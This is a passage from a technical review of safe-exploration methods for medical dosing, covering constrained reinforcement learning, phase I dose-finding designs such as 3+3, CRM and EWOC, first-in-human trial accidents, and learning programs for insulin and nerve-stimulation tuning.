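*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, with high probability, has "zero constraint violation" in every policy it uses. The method requires a known safe policy, meaning one with an expected cost below the limit. For each episode, it calculates a candidate policy and that policy's highest plausible expected cost. If this cost is above the limit, the method chooses between the two policies at random, as Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit method does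 between two treatments. For example, if the limit is 10, the safe policy's expected cost is 4 and the candidate's could be as high as 16, the method can use each policy half of the time. The expected cost averaged over the random choice is then at most 10, so the method records no violation. But half of the patients follow the candidate policy for the whole episode, with an expected cost of up to 16. The paper also covers limits on single steps, but these apply to the step's expected cost, which is also averaged over the random choice.

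The program must also be given the safe policy's cost. If it is not, it can use the safe policy repeatedly until the results show a clear enough margin below the limit. For a 30-step treatment with a maximum cost of 1 per step, a planned run of 10,000 episodes and a δ of 5%, it would need about 1,500 episodes to confirm a margin of 6 points. If no safe policy is known, Li and colleagues' method can only keep the total violation below a fixed amount, however long the program runs.

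Chen and colleagues limit expected cost without drawing lots. Their November 2026 method learns from human judgments about which of two results is more helpful or less harmful, and whether a single result is acceptable. It maximizes

expected benefit + η × the sum of log(margin) over all constraints,

where each margin is the distance from a limit and η is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the program away from the limit. The program also keeps its steps small enough that no update uses up more than half of any margin. A margin of 0.4 can therefore shrink to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but one update can never take it past zero.

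The program has to try slightly altered policies to find out which change would help, and the guarantee covers these too. By the union bound, a total risk of 5% over 2,000 updates allows a risk of 1 in 40,000 per update.

In the simulated problem with three constraints, none of the method's policies broke a limit in ten runs. The primal-dual method reached a higher final reward, but did so by breaking the limits. Chen and colleagues also adjusted a language model by training only eight numbers. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 and produced no unsafe policies in three runs. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were unsafe. In both tests, a policy counted as safe if its average harmlessness was high enough, so individual responses could still be harmful.

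The method also needs far more feedback than a clinic could collect. With the less noisy feedback, each run of the three-constraint test used about 6 million simulated episodes and more than a billion simulated judgments.

### Adapting to a new patient

These methods either learn one policy for everybody or start from scratch. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) instead prepare for a family of related problems, called tasks, and then adapt to a new one. In medicine, each patient could be a task and each course of treatment an episode.

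The program first practices in a simulator. It collects a set of simulated patients that resembles nearly everyone it is likely to meet, and finds a nearly optimal policy for each. It also finds one policy that is safe for all of them, with some margin to spare. When a real patient arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the policy that is safe for everybody.
2. Choose the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
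3. In each episode, use the candidate with a small probability and the safe policy otherwise.
4. Compare the average reward and cost with the predictions for a matching patient. If they differ too much, discard the candidate and try the next one.
5. If they agree, gradually use the candidate more often.

If γ is 0.9 and the safe policy has a margin of 1 point, the formula at first allows the candidate policy in at most one episode in 21. The draw is repeated for the same patient, so the limit applies to the average over that patient's own episodes. This is better for the patient than a draw that gives one person the safe policy and another the risky one. But the candidate may still do serious harm in any one episode, and a single episode can cause permanent injury.

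The simulated patients also have to match real ones extremely closely. With the same γ and margin, the theorem allows a difference of at most 1/1,538. A simulated patient whose chance of a bad reaction was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point would not be close enough. Unusual patients may have no match at all. The guarantee allows for this with a failure probability of

26δ + 9δ × ln(C),

where C is the number of simulated patients needed to represent nearly everyone. If C is 100 and δ is 0.1%, the failure probability is 6.7%. The program would have to start by drawing about 48 million simulated patients to achieve even this.

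Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on ten tasks in a seven-by-seven grid, where a program had to reach a goal without spending too long in unsafe squares. The tasks differed only in how often a move went in a random direction. The method stayed within the limit on all ten tasks and lost about half as much reward as the best of three competing methods. Ten tasks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

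The grid also made it easy to find a policy that was safe for every task, because any policy that was safe with the most random movement was safe with less. Patients can't always be ranked so that a treatment safe for the highest-risk patient is safe for the rest. One person may need a high dose to control a dangerous disease, while the same dose would injure another. If the program cannot tell them apart before treatment, no first dose is safe for both, so the method has no safe policy to start from.

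## Dose-finding trials

Cancer researchers were testing doses under a safety limit long before computer scientists studied safe exploration. A phase I trial is usually a new drug's first test in people. Doctors start with a low dose and choose each later dose from the results so far. They count *dose-limiting toxicities* (DLTs), which are side effects severe enough, by the trial's protocol, to count against raising the dose. The trial looks for the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD), at which the chance of a DLT equals a preset target, θ:

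P(DLT at the MTD) = θ.

Phase I trials are meant to find a safety limit, unlike most of the programs described so far, which are meant to stay within one. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, attribute this to an assumption that higher doses of a cancer drug are both more effective and more toxic.

### The 3+3 rule

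The traditional design needs no computer:

1. Give three patients the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a DLT, give the next three patients the next higher dose.
3. If one of them has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose, and go higher only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, stop. The MTD is usually taken to be the highest dose with at most one DLT among six patients.

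If the true chance of a DLT is p, the chance that the trial moves to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance of no DLT in the first three patients, and the second is the chance of one DLT in the first three and none in the next three. At a dose that is toxic to half of patients, the terms are 12.5% and 4.7%, which add up to about 17%.

| True chance of a DLT | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
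|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% |

About one trial in six would therefore give the next three people a higher dose after testing one that is toxic to half of patients. The rule can also be too cautious, since it stops 40% of the time at a dose with a 25% risk, which many cancer trials would accept. Its final answer is imprecise too, because one DLT in six patients is compatible with a true risk of up to 58%.

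Wheeler and colleagues criticize the rule for raising doses slowly, ignoring results from other doses and having no target. Doctors still use it widely.

### Learning from all the doses

The *continual reassessment method* (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990, uses every result to update the estimates for every dose. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, describes the usual version. The designers first guess the chance of a DLT at each dose. A model with a single unknown number, a, then adjusts all the guesses together:

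chance of a DLT = (initial guess)ᵃ.

If a is 1, the guesses are right. If it is below 1, every dose is more toxic than expected.

Suppose the target is 25%, and one of the first three patients at 300 mg has a DLT. The value of *a* that best fits this result is 0.79.

| Dose | Initial guess | Estimate after one DLT in three patients at 300 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 9% |
| 200 mg | 12% | 19% |
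| 300 mg | 25% | 33% |
| 400 mg | 40% | 48% |

The next patient gets 200 mg, the dose whose estimate is now closest to the target. A real trial would also give some weight to the initial guesses, so one DLT would change the estimates less.

Choosing the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target treats an overdose and an underdose as equally bad. If the target is 35% and the two nearest doses have estimated risks of 20% and 45%, the method selects the dose with the 45% risk.

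### Capping the chance of an overdose

In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed *escalation with overdose control* (EWOC) to make the choice less symmetrical. After each result, a program calculates the probability that each dose is above the MTD. The next patient gets the highest dose for which this probability is no more than a cap, α. Suppose the calculation gives these results:

| Dose | Probability that the dose is above the MTD |
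|---|---|
| 100 mg | 2% |
| 200 mg | 9% |
| 300 mg | 22% |
| 400 mg | 41% |

With the common cap of 25%, the next patient gets 300 mg. The dose would be 200 mg with a cap of 10% and 400 mg with a cap of 50%. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, show that a cap of α amounts to treating an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size, which is three times as bad at 25% and nine times at 10%.

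*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used this method. Each new patient got the largest dose that had less than a 25% probability of carrying a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) risk above 33%.

The two percentages in that rule are easy to confuse. The 25% limits the chance of choosing too high a dose, while the 33% is the share of patients who may have a DLT at an acceptable dose. Cancer trials often accept a DLT in a quarter to a third of patients at the target dose, so the cap controls overdosing and not injury. Suppose the 300 mg dose has a DLT risk of 20% if it is below the MTD and 45% if it is above. The next patient's risk is then

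0.78 × 20% + 0.22 × 45% ≈ 25%.

Even if a trial with a target DLT rate of one third found the MTD immediately and gave it to 30 patients, about ten would have a DLT. According to Tighiouart and Rogatko, designers set the target high when the toxicity is reversible and low when it is life-threatening. Most participants have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments, which makes a high target easier to defend, but it would be indefensible in a trial of healthy volunteers.

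### What the overdose probability depends on

The 22% in the example is a degree of belief about where the MTD lies, based on the results so far and on assumptions made before the trial. *GUIP1*, a paper on software for phase I trials, interprets the cap as a limit on the expected share of patients who get more than the MTD. In a trial of 40 patients with a cap of 25%, the limit would be ten patients. But all 40 doses depend on the same estimate, so most patients could be overdosed in one trial and none in another.

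Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a 1999 trial in Philadelphia that tested the drug R115777 at doses between 60 and 600 mg/m², with a target of one third. After 33 patients, the estimate of the MTD was still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 536 mg/m². During the trial, the researchers had raised the cap from 30% to 50%, as many trials do to reach the MTD sooner. The dose for the 34th patient was 328 mg/m², which was as likely to be above the MTD as below it.

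A cap also does little to slow the first increase. If the designers consider every MTD in the range equally likely, and the first patient has no DLT at the lowest dose, the formula sets the second dose 30% of the way up the range. In the Philadelphia trial that would be 222 mg/m², almost four times the first dose. Wheeler and colleagues note that doctors may find such an increase too large. A separate limit on the size of each increase prevents this.

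Raising the cap on a fixed schedule can also lead the program to recommend a higher dose just after a patient has had a DLT. Wheeler and colleagues therefore raise the cap only after patients without one. In their design for 40 patients with a target of one third, the cap starts at 25% and rises by about two percentage points after each such patient except the first, until it reaches 50%. In simulations with ten toxicity curves and 1,000 trials per curve, this found the MTD more reliably than a fixed cap of 25% in most cases.

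The cap can also fail if the model assumes the wrong shape for the toxicity curve. Lee simulated 3,500 trials of 45 patients, comparing five models of toxicity under the same strict settings, a target of 10% and a cap of 5%. When toxicity rose exponentially with the dose, trials using a model that assumed a straight line finished about 10% above the MTD and had an average of 5.7 DLTs each. Trials using a flexible model, which assumed only that toxicity never falls as the dose rises, finished within about 1% of the MTD and averaged 0.7 DLTs. When the true curve was a straight line, the flexible model was less accurate, with an average error of 4.0% compared with 1.2% for the straight-line model.

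All these calculations assume that everybody has the same MTD. Suppose a dose causes a DLT in 10% of one half of the patients and 56% of the other half. The average is 33%, so a trial with a target of one third would correctly report this dose as the MTD, although more than half of the vulnerable patients cannot tolerate it. Tighiouart and Rogatko extend the method to calculate a separate MTD from each patient's characteristics. Using a trial of the drug ABR-217620, they show that ignoring an important predictor of toxicity would cause severe side effects in many patients and leave many others with too low a dose.

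### How often patients are injured

The largest recent analysis covers 13,847 patients with solid tumors in 465 phase I trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. According to Healio's *Response rates nearly double in phase 1 trials of cancer therapies* (2023), 0.7% of patients, or about 97 people, died from the treatment. At that rate, a trial of 30 patients has a 19% chance of at least one death, if deaths are independent. The risk was slightly higher for older and sicker people, according to the institute's interview with one of the researchers, *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants*.

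Children's trials have had a higher death rate. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* combined 170 trials published between 2004 and 2015, with 4,604 patients, and found that drugs caused fatal side effects in 2.1% of patients. It also counted 4,675 drug-related side effects of grade 3 (severe) or grade 4 (life-threatening), an average of about one per patient. Tumors shrank or disappeared in about 10% of patients overall, but in only 3% of those with solid tumors.

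DLTs are only a small part of the severe toxicity. *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults* reports DLTs in 8.1% of enrollments in phase I trials at one center, but grade 3 events in 54.7% and grade 4 events in 27%. Some of these events may have come from the cancer rather than the drug. Protocols also exclude many side effects from the DLT count. The R115777 trial counted only those in the first three weeks, and did not count severe nausea or vomiting. The chance of a severe side effect at a dose with a 25% DLT risk could therefore be much higher than 25%, though a patient might reasonably take the two to be the same.

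### Machine-learning designs

Computer scientists have proposed designs that also learn how well each dose works. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), which is designed to help as many trial patients as possible while keeping their average toxicity below a limit with high probability. Like the CRM, it uses a one-parameter toxicity model. Among the doses it classes as admissible, it picks the one with the highest plausible benefit.

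SEEDA also uses optimistic estimates of toxicity. It adds a margin for uncertainty to the exponent *a*, which lowers the estimated toxicity of every dose. If the estimated risk is 40% with *a* equal to 1, a margin of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4¹·⁵, or about 25%, and the dose falls within a limit of 35%. Shen and colleagues prove that the program very probably keeps the safe doses and, given enough patients, excludes the unsafe ones, but patients may receive unsafe doses before then.

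In the main simulation, which the researchers repeated 1,000 times, the program treated 300 groups of three patients. The toxicity limit was 35%.

| Dose | True toxicity | True chance of benefit | Share of patients under SEEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 31.7% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 12.1% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 5.1% |

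Average toxicity was about 20%, well within the limit. But 17% of patients, or about 155 out of 900, received a dose that was itself above the limit and worked no better than dose 3. The CRM gave such doses to 63% of patients. It favored dose 5 because its 45% toxicity is closer to the 35% target than 20% is. The researchers did not compare SEEDA with EWOC, which was designed to correct this fault.

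SEEDA recommended dose 3 or 4 in 95% of trials. However, Lee says phase I trials usually have roughly 30 to 50 patients, so results with 900 patients are weak evidence of how SEEDA would perform in practice. SEEDA also begins by trying every dose once, so in this simulation three patients would get dose 6 before the program had learned anything from the lower doses. The chance that at least one of them would suffer toxicity is 94%.

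Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, consider such a start unusable in practice. Their design, SAFE-T, starts with the lowest dose and never skips a level. It models toxicity and benefit separately for each patient group, such as men and women, while sharing information between the groups. It allows a dose for a group only if a cautious estimate of the dose's toxicity in that group is within the limit. SAFE-T first explores the allowed doses, then looks for the most beneficial one. If it repeatedly finds no allowed dose, it ends the trial.

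The researchers tested SAFE-T in 18 invented scenarios, with 100 trials of 51 patients in each. Its rate of doses above the toxicity limit was the lowest or nearly the lowest in 16 scenarios. The 3+3 rule was safer in some scenarios, partly because it often stopped early, but was poor at finding the best dose. In a separate test with unequal groups, both the 3+3 rule and the CRM gave many more unsafe doses to the group more sensitive to the drug.

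SAFE-T's theorem guarantees a probability of about 1 − δ or more that every dose in the trial will be within the toxicity limit. With a δ of 5% and 48 patients after the first three, the union bound allows a risk of 1 in 960 for each choice. The theorem assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the distribution the program starts with, but the test curves did not. In a version that could choose any dose in a range, between 21% and 26% of patients in some groups received a dose above the limit.

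The newest of the three designs has no toxicity limit, so a large enough benefit can outweigh poor safety. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, designed it for phase IIb trials, which compare several doses after the first safety tests. For each new participant, the program draws plausible values for every dose's benefit and safety, combines them into a weighted score for each dose, and repeats this many times. The participant's chance of getting a dose is the share of draws in which that dose scores best.

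In 1,000 simulated trials of 200 people, with a placebo and three doses, this method lost the least safety, followed by equal randomization and then a version that considered only benefit. But Kanrar and colleagues recommend giving each participant at least a 10% chance of receiving each treatment, so that the final comparison stays reliable. If the first 24 people were randomized equally, as in the simulations, even the worst dose would go to about 24 of the 200 people in total. That may be acceptable for a dose that is only less effective, but a harmful dose would need a separate stopping rule.

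No published trial appears to have used SEEDA, SAFE-T or the risk-inclusive bandit to choose doses for patients. The papers report simulations and analyses of data from finished studies. Shen and colleagues had real data only on how well doses worked, so they had to invent the toxicity results. Kanrar and colleagues applied their method to data from a completed hair loss trial. Chien and colleagues expect the complexity of their models to discourage adoption. The CRM and EWOC are still the learning programs with a record of use in real phase I trials.

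### Two accidents with healthy volunteers

None of these designs can correct a badly chosen first dose. In March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. All six became ill within 90 minutes and soon had multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The starting dose was well below the level that the usual calculation allowed. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2005 takes the highest dose that did no harm in animals, converts it to a human dose by body size, and normally divides by at least ten. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, so the calculation gives

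50 / 3.1 / 10 ≈ 1.6 mg/kg.

The men received 0.1 mg/kg, one sixteenth of that amount. But later research found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the receptor that the drug activates in people. The drug's safety in monkeys was therefore poor evidence that it would be safe in people, and dividing the dose by ten could not make up for this.

A calculation based on the drug's action would have given a different answer. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

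c / (c + K),

where c is its concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of them. At 0.1 mg/kg, c was about ten times K, so the drug would have occupied about 91% of the receptors. An occupancy of 10% would have required a dose about 90 times smaller, or 0.001 mg/kg.

The staff also gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. By the time the first reactions were clearly serious, everyone had been treated.

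The second accident happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016, during a trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg and ten-day courses of up to 20 mg a day without serious harm, so the starting dose was not the problem. The next group took 50 mg a day. By the fifth day each person had taken 250 mg in total, while no earlier volunteer had taken more than 200 mg. One man went to hospital that evening, and the next morning the staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man in hospital died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. An expert committee convened by the French medicines agency criticized the large final increase because much smaller doses already blocked almost all of the enzyme.

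### Leaving time between people

*Staggered dosing* means treating one person first and waiting before treating the others. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of seriously injuring each of six volunteers. If all six get it at once, the expected number of injuries is three. If one person goes first and any injury ends the trial, it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (5 × 0.5) = 1.75.

Treating people one at a time and stopping at the first injury would lower the expected number of injuries to just under one. For a drug that injures everybody, as TGN1412 did, dosing one volunteer first reduces the number of injuries from six to one. Staggering the doses has little effect on rare injuries, because the first volunteer will probably be unharmed.

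The wait between first doses also has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. A one-day wait would have protected most of the volunteers in London but not those in Rennes, where symptoms began on the fifth day. The staff in Rennes needed to stop all dosing as soon as one person became seriously ill, at least until they knew the cause.

In cancer trials, doctors usually judge toxicity after a treatment cycle of three to six weeks, and new patients may not be able to wait that long. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that EWOC can choose a dose before all earlier results are in. This avoids delays, but a program that assumes patients with missing results had no DLT could raise the dose just before those patients have one.

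The European Medicines Agency issued guidance for first-in-human trials in 2007, after the London accident, and extended it in 2017, after the one in Rennes. Under the revised guideline, sponsors should consider both the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people and the highest dose that was safe in animals. The guideline also calls for treating one volunteer alone at the start of each new dose group, followed by a justified waiting period, and for a maximum exposure set in advance and rules for when to stop. US guidance on cell and gene therapies recommends a gap between treating one patient and the next, because these treatments can have delayed effects and may be impossible to withdraw.

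Starting doses for advanced cancer can be higher, since patients also lose time on a dose too low to work. International guidance adopted in Europe and the US often allows one tenth of the dose that severely harms 10% of rodents, if other species tolerate that smaller dose. For drugs that stimulate the immune system, the guidance recommends starting from the lowest active dose instead.

### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

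Searching for the MTD made sense for older chemotherapy, which usually killed more tumor cells at higher doses and which patients took in short courses. Many newer drugs block a specific target, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose adds toxicity without benefit. Patients may also take them for years, so a moderate side effect that would not count as a DLT can become a reason to stop treatment.

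The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses. Its final guidance, from August 2024, recommends comparing several doses before a company applies for approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The first trial of the lung cancer drug sotorasib found no DLTs even at 960 mg a day, the highest dose tested. The FDA approved that dose in 2021 but required the company to compare it with 240 mg.

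Under this approach the MTD becomes an upper limit instead of the goal, which should spare many patients unnecessary toxicity. But only large differences can be detected in small comparisons. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, doses 3 and 4 are equally effective, with toxicity rates of 15% and 20%. With 30 patients on each dose, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, twice the difference. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 900 patients per dose. The FDA does not require statistical proof from these comparisons that one dose is better, so doctors still have to rely partly on judgment to choose between similar doses.

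## Insulin, nerve stimulation and intensive care

Phase I trials look for one dose that suits a whole group. People who take insulin, use a nerve stimulator or are in intensive care need treatment tailored to them, and their doctors may adjust it many times. Researchers have built learning programs for all three kinds of treatment, but have used few of them to treat people.

### Fast lows and slow highs

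People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they need a steady background supply and an extra dose, called a *bolus*, with each meal. If the bolus is too small, glucose stays high (above 180 mg/dL), and years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. If the bolus is too large, glucose can fall below 70 mg/dL within hours, and a severe low can cause seizures, coma or death. The next dose can correct a high, but nobody can remove insulin from the body after a low begins. A designer can therefore put a strict constraint on lows and aim to reduce highs over time.

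Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, did this for ten simulated adults. Each adult ate the same meal, containing 80 grams of carbohydrate, 15 times. The program started with a bolus of 0.5 units and could go up to 20. The lowest sensor reading between the meal's peak and six hours after eating had to be at least 70. Like SafeOpt, the program allowed a dose only if the lower edge of its uncertainty band for that reading met the limit. It also added a penalty that grew without bound as the lower edge approached the limit.

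The program found the best dose within five meals for every patient, and true glucose stayed above 70 after all 150 meals. Some sensor readings fell below 70, but only because the simulated sensor was noisy. For comparison, the researchers tried an older method that favors doses with a high estimated chance of being safe but does not forbid the others. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle say some of the doses it chose would have killed a real patient.

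The best dose for the first patient was about 6 units, so the cautious starting dose of 0.5 units would have left glucose high after the first meal. High glucose is acceptable for a few meals. A tiny bolus is a safe default only because the background insulin continues, since stopping all insulin can become life-threatening within a day or so.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022) ran a harder test in *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization*, giving ten simulated adults three meals of varying size a day for three weeks. Glucose fell slightly below 70 after five of the 630 meals, or 0.8%, and never fell below 54, the threshold for a severe low. But all five lows happened to two of the ten patients, so the program broke the constraint for 20% of people. One of the two had a low after 4.8% of meals, six times the average.

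The count by patient is the relevant one for the theorem. Like SafeOpt's theorem, it covers all of a patient's doses together and needs an upper limit on the RKHS norm.

### A limit on both sides

*ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 after every dose. This makes a safe first dose harder to find, because a zero dose can let glucose rise above 180 after a large meal. ESCADA instead starts from a dose calculator, a formula similar to the one in the Seldonian insulin experiment, and cautiously tries nearby doses.

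The researchers tested the program on 30 simulated patients, including ten adolescents and ten children. Each patient had 30 different meals, and the program chose a dose 15 times for each meal, for a total of 13,500 doses.

| Method | Lows | Highs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose calculator | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| ESCADA without its safety rule | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| ESCADA | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| ESCADA, starting from a calculator tuned to each patient | 0.07% | 0.2% |

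ESCADA's theorem also covers all of a patient's doses, but only if the starting doses are safe. The untuned calculator often failed to provide safe ones, and Demirel and colleagues attribute ESCADA's remaining errors to this. Tuning the calculator prevented more than three quarters of the remaining low blood sugar episodes. Somebody would have to tune the calculator for a real patient before the program could protect that patient.

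The lows were probably unevenly distributed between patients here too. With the untuned calculator, the standard deviation of ESCADA's rate of lows across patients was 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the average rate. The table also covers only glucose 150 minutes after the meal. Mealtime insulin can act for four hours or more, so a low after three hours would not appear in these figures. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's six-hour minimum is a better measure of safety.

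A second test shows why lows need their own constraint. Demirel and colleagues had an ordinary bandit algorithm maximize a single score based on how close glucose came to a target of 112.5. With three reasonable versions of the score, the algorithm caused lows after 26%, 29% and 6% of meals, compared with 0.05% for ESCADA in the same test. All three versions weighted errors above and below the target equally, even though a reading 50 points above it (162.5) is within the safe range and a reading 50 points below it (62.5) is a low.

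### Insulin trials in people

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a dosing program on 16 patients in a Shanghai hospital. The program had learned from the records of 12,981 earlier inpatients. It first built a model of how glucose responds to treatment, then learned to choose doses by trying them on this model. At the same time, it learned to imitate doctors, which was meant to keep its doses within a reasonable range. Doctors in the trial reviewed each recommendation and accepted 90.2% of them.

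Over five days, the share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 86%. It was below 70 for 1.2% of the first day and 1.3% of the last, or about 19 minutes on the last day. None of the 16 patients had a low that required medical intervention, but with so few patients, that is compatible with a true risk of up to 17% per patient.

The trial had no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway because patients eat regular meals and get close attention. The doctors may also have rejected the most dangerous doses, so the safety record cannot be credited to the program alone. Since the program had learned its policy from old records, the trial did not test whether a program can safely explore doses on patients.

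Controlled trials of dosing advice are feasible. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with people who inject insulin for type 1 diabetes, although the system did not use reinforcement learning. A June 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, mentions a test of reinforcement learning for high-fat meals followed by exercise, but describes such programs as research tools, not an established part of care. Some researchers want to automate meal doses completely. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a July 2026 review, describes a reinforcement learning program for this purpose that its developers tested on virtual patients without entering their meals into the system.

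### Fixed limits in insulin pumps

Automated insulin systems in use today connect a glucose sensor to a pump. They adjust background insulin automatically, but most still require the user to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and request a bolus. Manufacturers also build in limits that do not depend on what the system learns.

Control-IQ, a program in Tandem insulin pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it reduces background insulin if predicted glucose is below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it below 70. If predicted glucose is above 180, it can give an automatic correction of 60% of the calculated dose, at most once an hour.

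The 60% rule protects people whose settings are wrong. Suppose predicted glucose is 200, the target is 110, and the settings assume that one unit lowers glucose by 50 points. The full correction would be 1.8 units, so the pump gives 1.08. If one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 75 points, the full correction would bring it down to 65, which is too low, while the reduced dose brings it to 119.

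A limit of this kind applies to every dose with certainty, so there is no δ to divide among patients. But it restricts the dose, not the resulting glucose level. If a user overestimates a meal and takes 3 units too many, the pump can only stop the background insulin. At one unit an hour, withholding the excess would take three hours, and the user's glucose could fall too low before then. The same limit can also be too strict for one person and too loose for another. Fixed limits therefore work best around a learning program, which can look for better doses within them but can't exceed them, however wrong its model is.

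### Tuning a stimulator

A nerve stimulator sends electrical pulses to the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve. Most brain stimulation still runs at fixed settings that clinicians adjust using patients' feedback, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025). *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) describes how clinicians treating Parkinson's disease typically test four electrode configurations and raise the current in each until side effects persist. Clinicians therefore exceed the safety limit in order to find it. This is tolerable when the side effect is tingling or a muscle contraction that stops when they lower the current, but it would not be if the side effect were a seizure.

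Some devices for epilepsy and movement disorders already adjust stimulation to the patient's brain signals, but they do not necessarily learn. A device can switch on whenever a signal crosses a fixed threshold, and in the early versions that Grado and colleagues discuss, someone had to set that threshold by hand. Their program learned such settings, but only in a computer model of Parkinson's disease.

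SafeOpt's original tests on spinal stimulation used recordings from injured rats, so its choices put no animal at risk. In 2018, Yanan Sui and colleagues reported clinical experiments with a successor, StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. They concluded that it could tune spinal stimulation in patients safely and effectively.

In 2022, Parisa Sarikhani and colleagues tested automatic programming of deep brain stimulation in 15 people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A smartwatch measured each person's tremor, and a program used the result to choose the next setting. In one version, a clinician set the highest safe current in advance, and in another, the program used safe Bayesian optimization to find the limit itself. The program needed about 15 trials with the clinician's limit and about 18 without it. The best automatic settings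 reduced tremor about as well as the patients' usual ones.

### When the response is hard to measure

A watch can detect a change in tremor quickly, but effects on mood, attention or memory are much harder to measure. Researchers express the size of these effects as *Cohen's d*, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual measurements. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) collected 42 studies of stimulation and drugs and found an average d of 0.42. About a third had a d below 0.2.

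Small effects require many more trials. To measure an effect with a standard error half its size, a program needs about 11 trials at one setting if the effect size d is 0.6, but 400 if d is 0.1. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated patients who each went through 1,200 trials, with two adjustable settings, pulse strength and pulse length. At a d of 0.1, the program could measure only three combinations of these settings that precisely.

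When d was above 0.3, all the standard methods found settings with more than 80% of the best possible effect. When d was 0.1, the best of them achieved only 22%. These methods spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range. A setting at the edge has tested neighbors on only one side, so the model stays more uncertain there than in the middle, and a program that looks for uncertainty keeps returning to the edges.

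In a patient, these wasted trials would do harm, because stimulation at the low edge is too weak to help and stimulation at the high edge is at the limit of what the patient can tolerate. The simulated programs never crossed this limit, but only because the researchers had given them its exact location. A program that had to learn the limit from equally noisy measurements would face a harder problem. SafeOpt might do especially badly, because it expands its safe set by testing the edge.

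The researchers corrected the fault by using a model that assumes no uncertainty at the edges, so the program has no reason to explore them. This raised the result at a d of 0.1 from 22% to 70%. But the correction also assumes that the edges offer no benefit, which was true of the simulated patients by design.

In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) tuned stimulation in six rats to shorten their reaction times on a task with changing rules. Several rats did best close to the highest permitted current, and the researchers had adapted the model so that it could find such settings. The only safety constraint was a fixed range of 0 to 350 microamperes. The program could not go outside this range and did not learn a separate limit for each rat.

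After 775 trials over five days, the program had found a useful setting for every rat. In a follow-up test, these settings shortened reactions by more than 50 milliseconds on average, about as much as the standard current of 300 microamperes. The program was faster than the researchers, who had needed months of manual testing to choose the standard current. In most of the rats, however, the current that gave the fastest reactions also slightly reduced accuracy. A somewhat lower current could improve both speed and accuracy. As with insulin, a program that optimizes a single measure can miss harm that shows up in another.

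### Learning from records in sepsis

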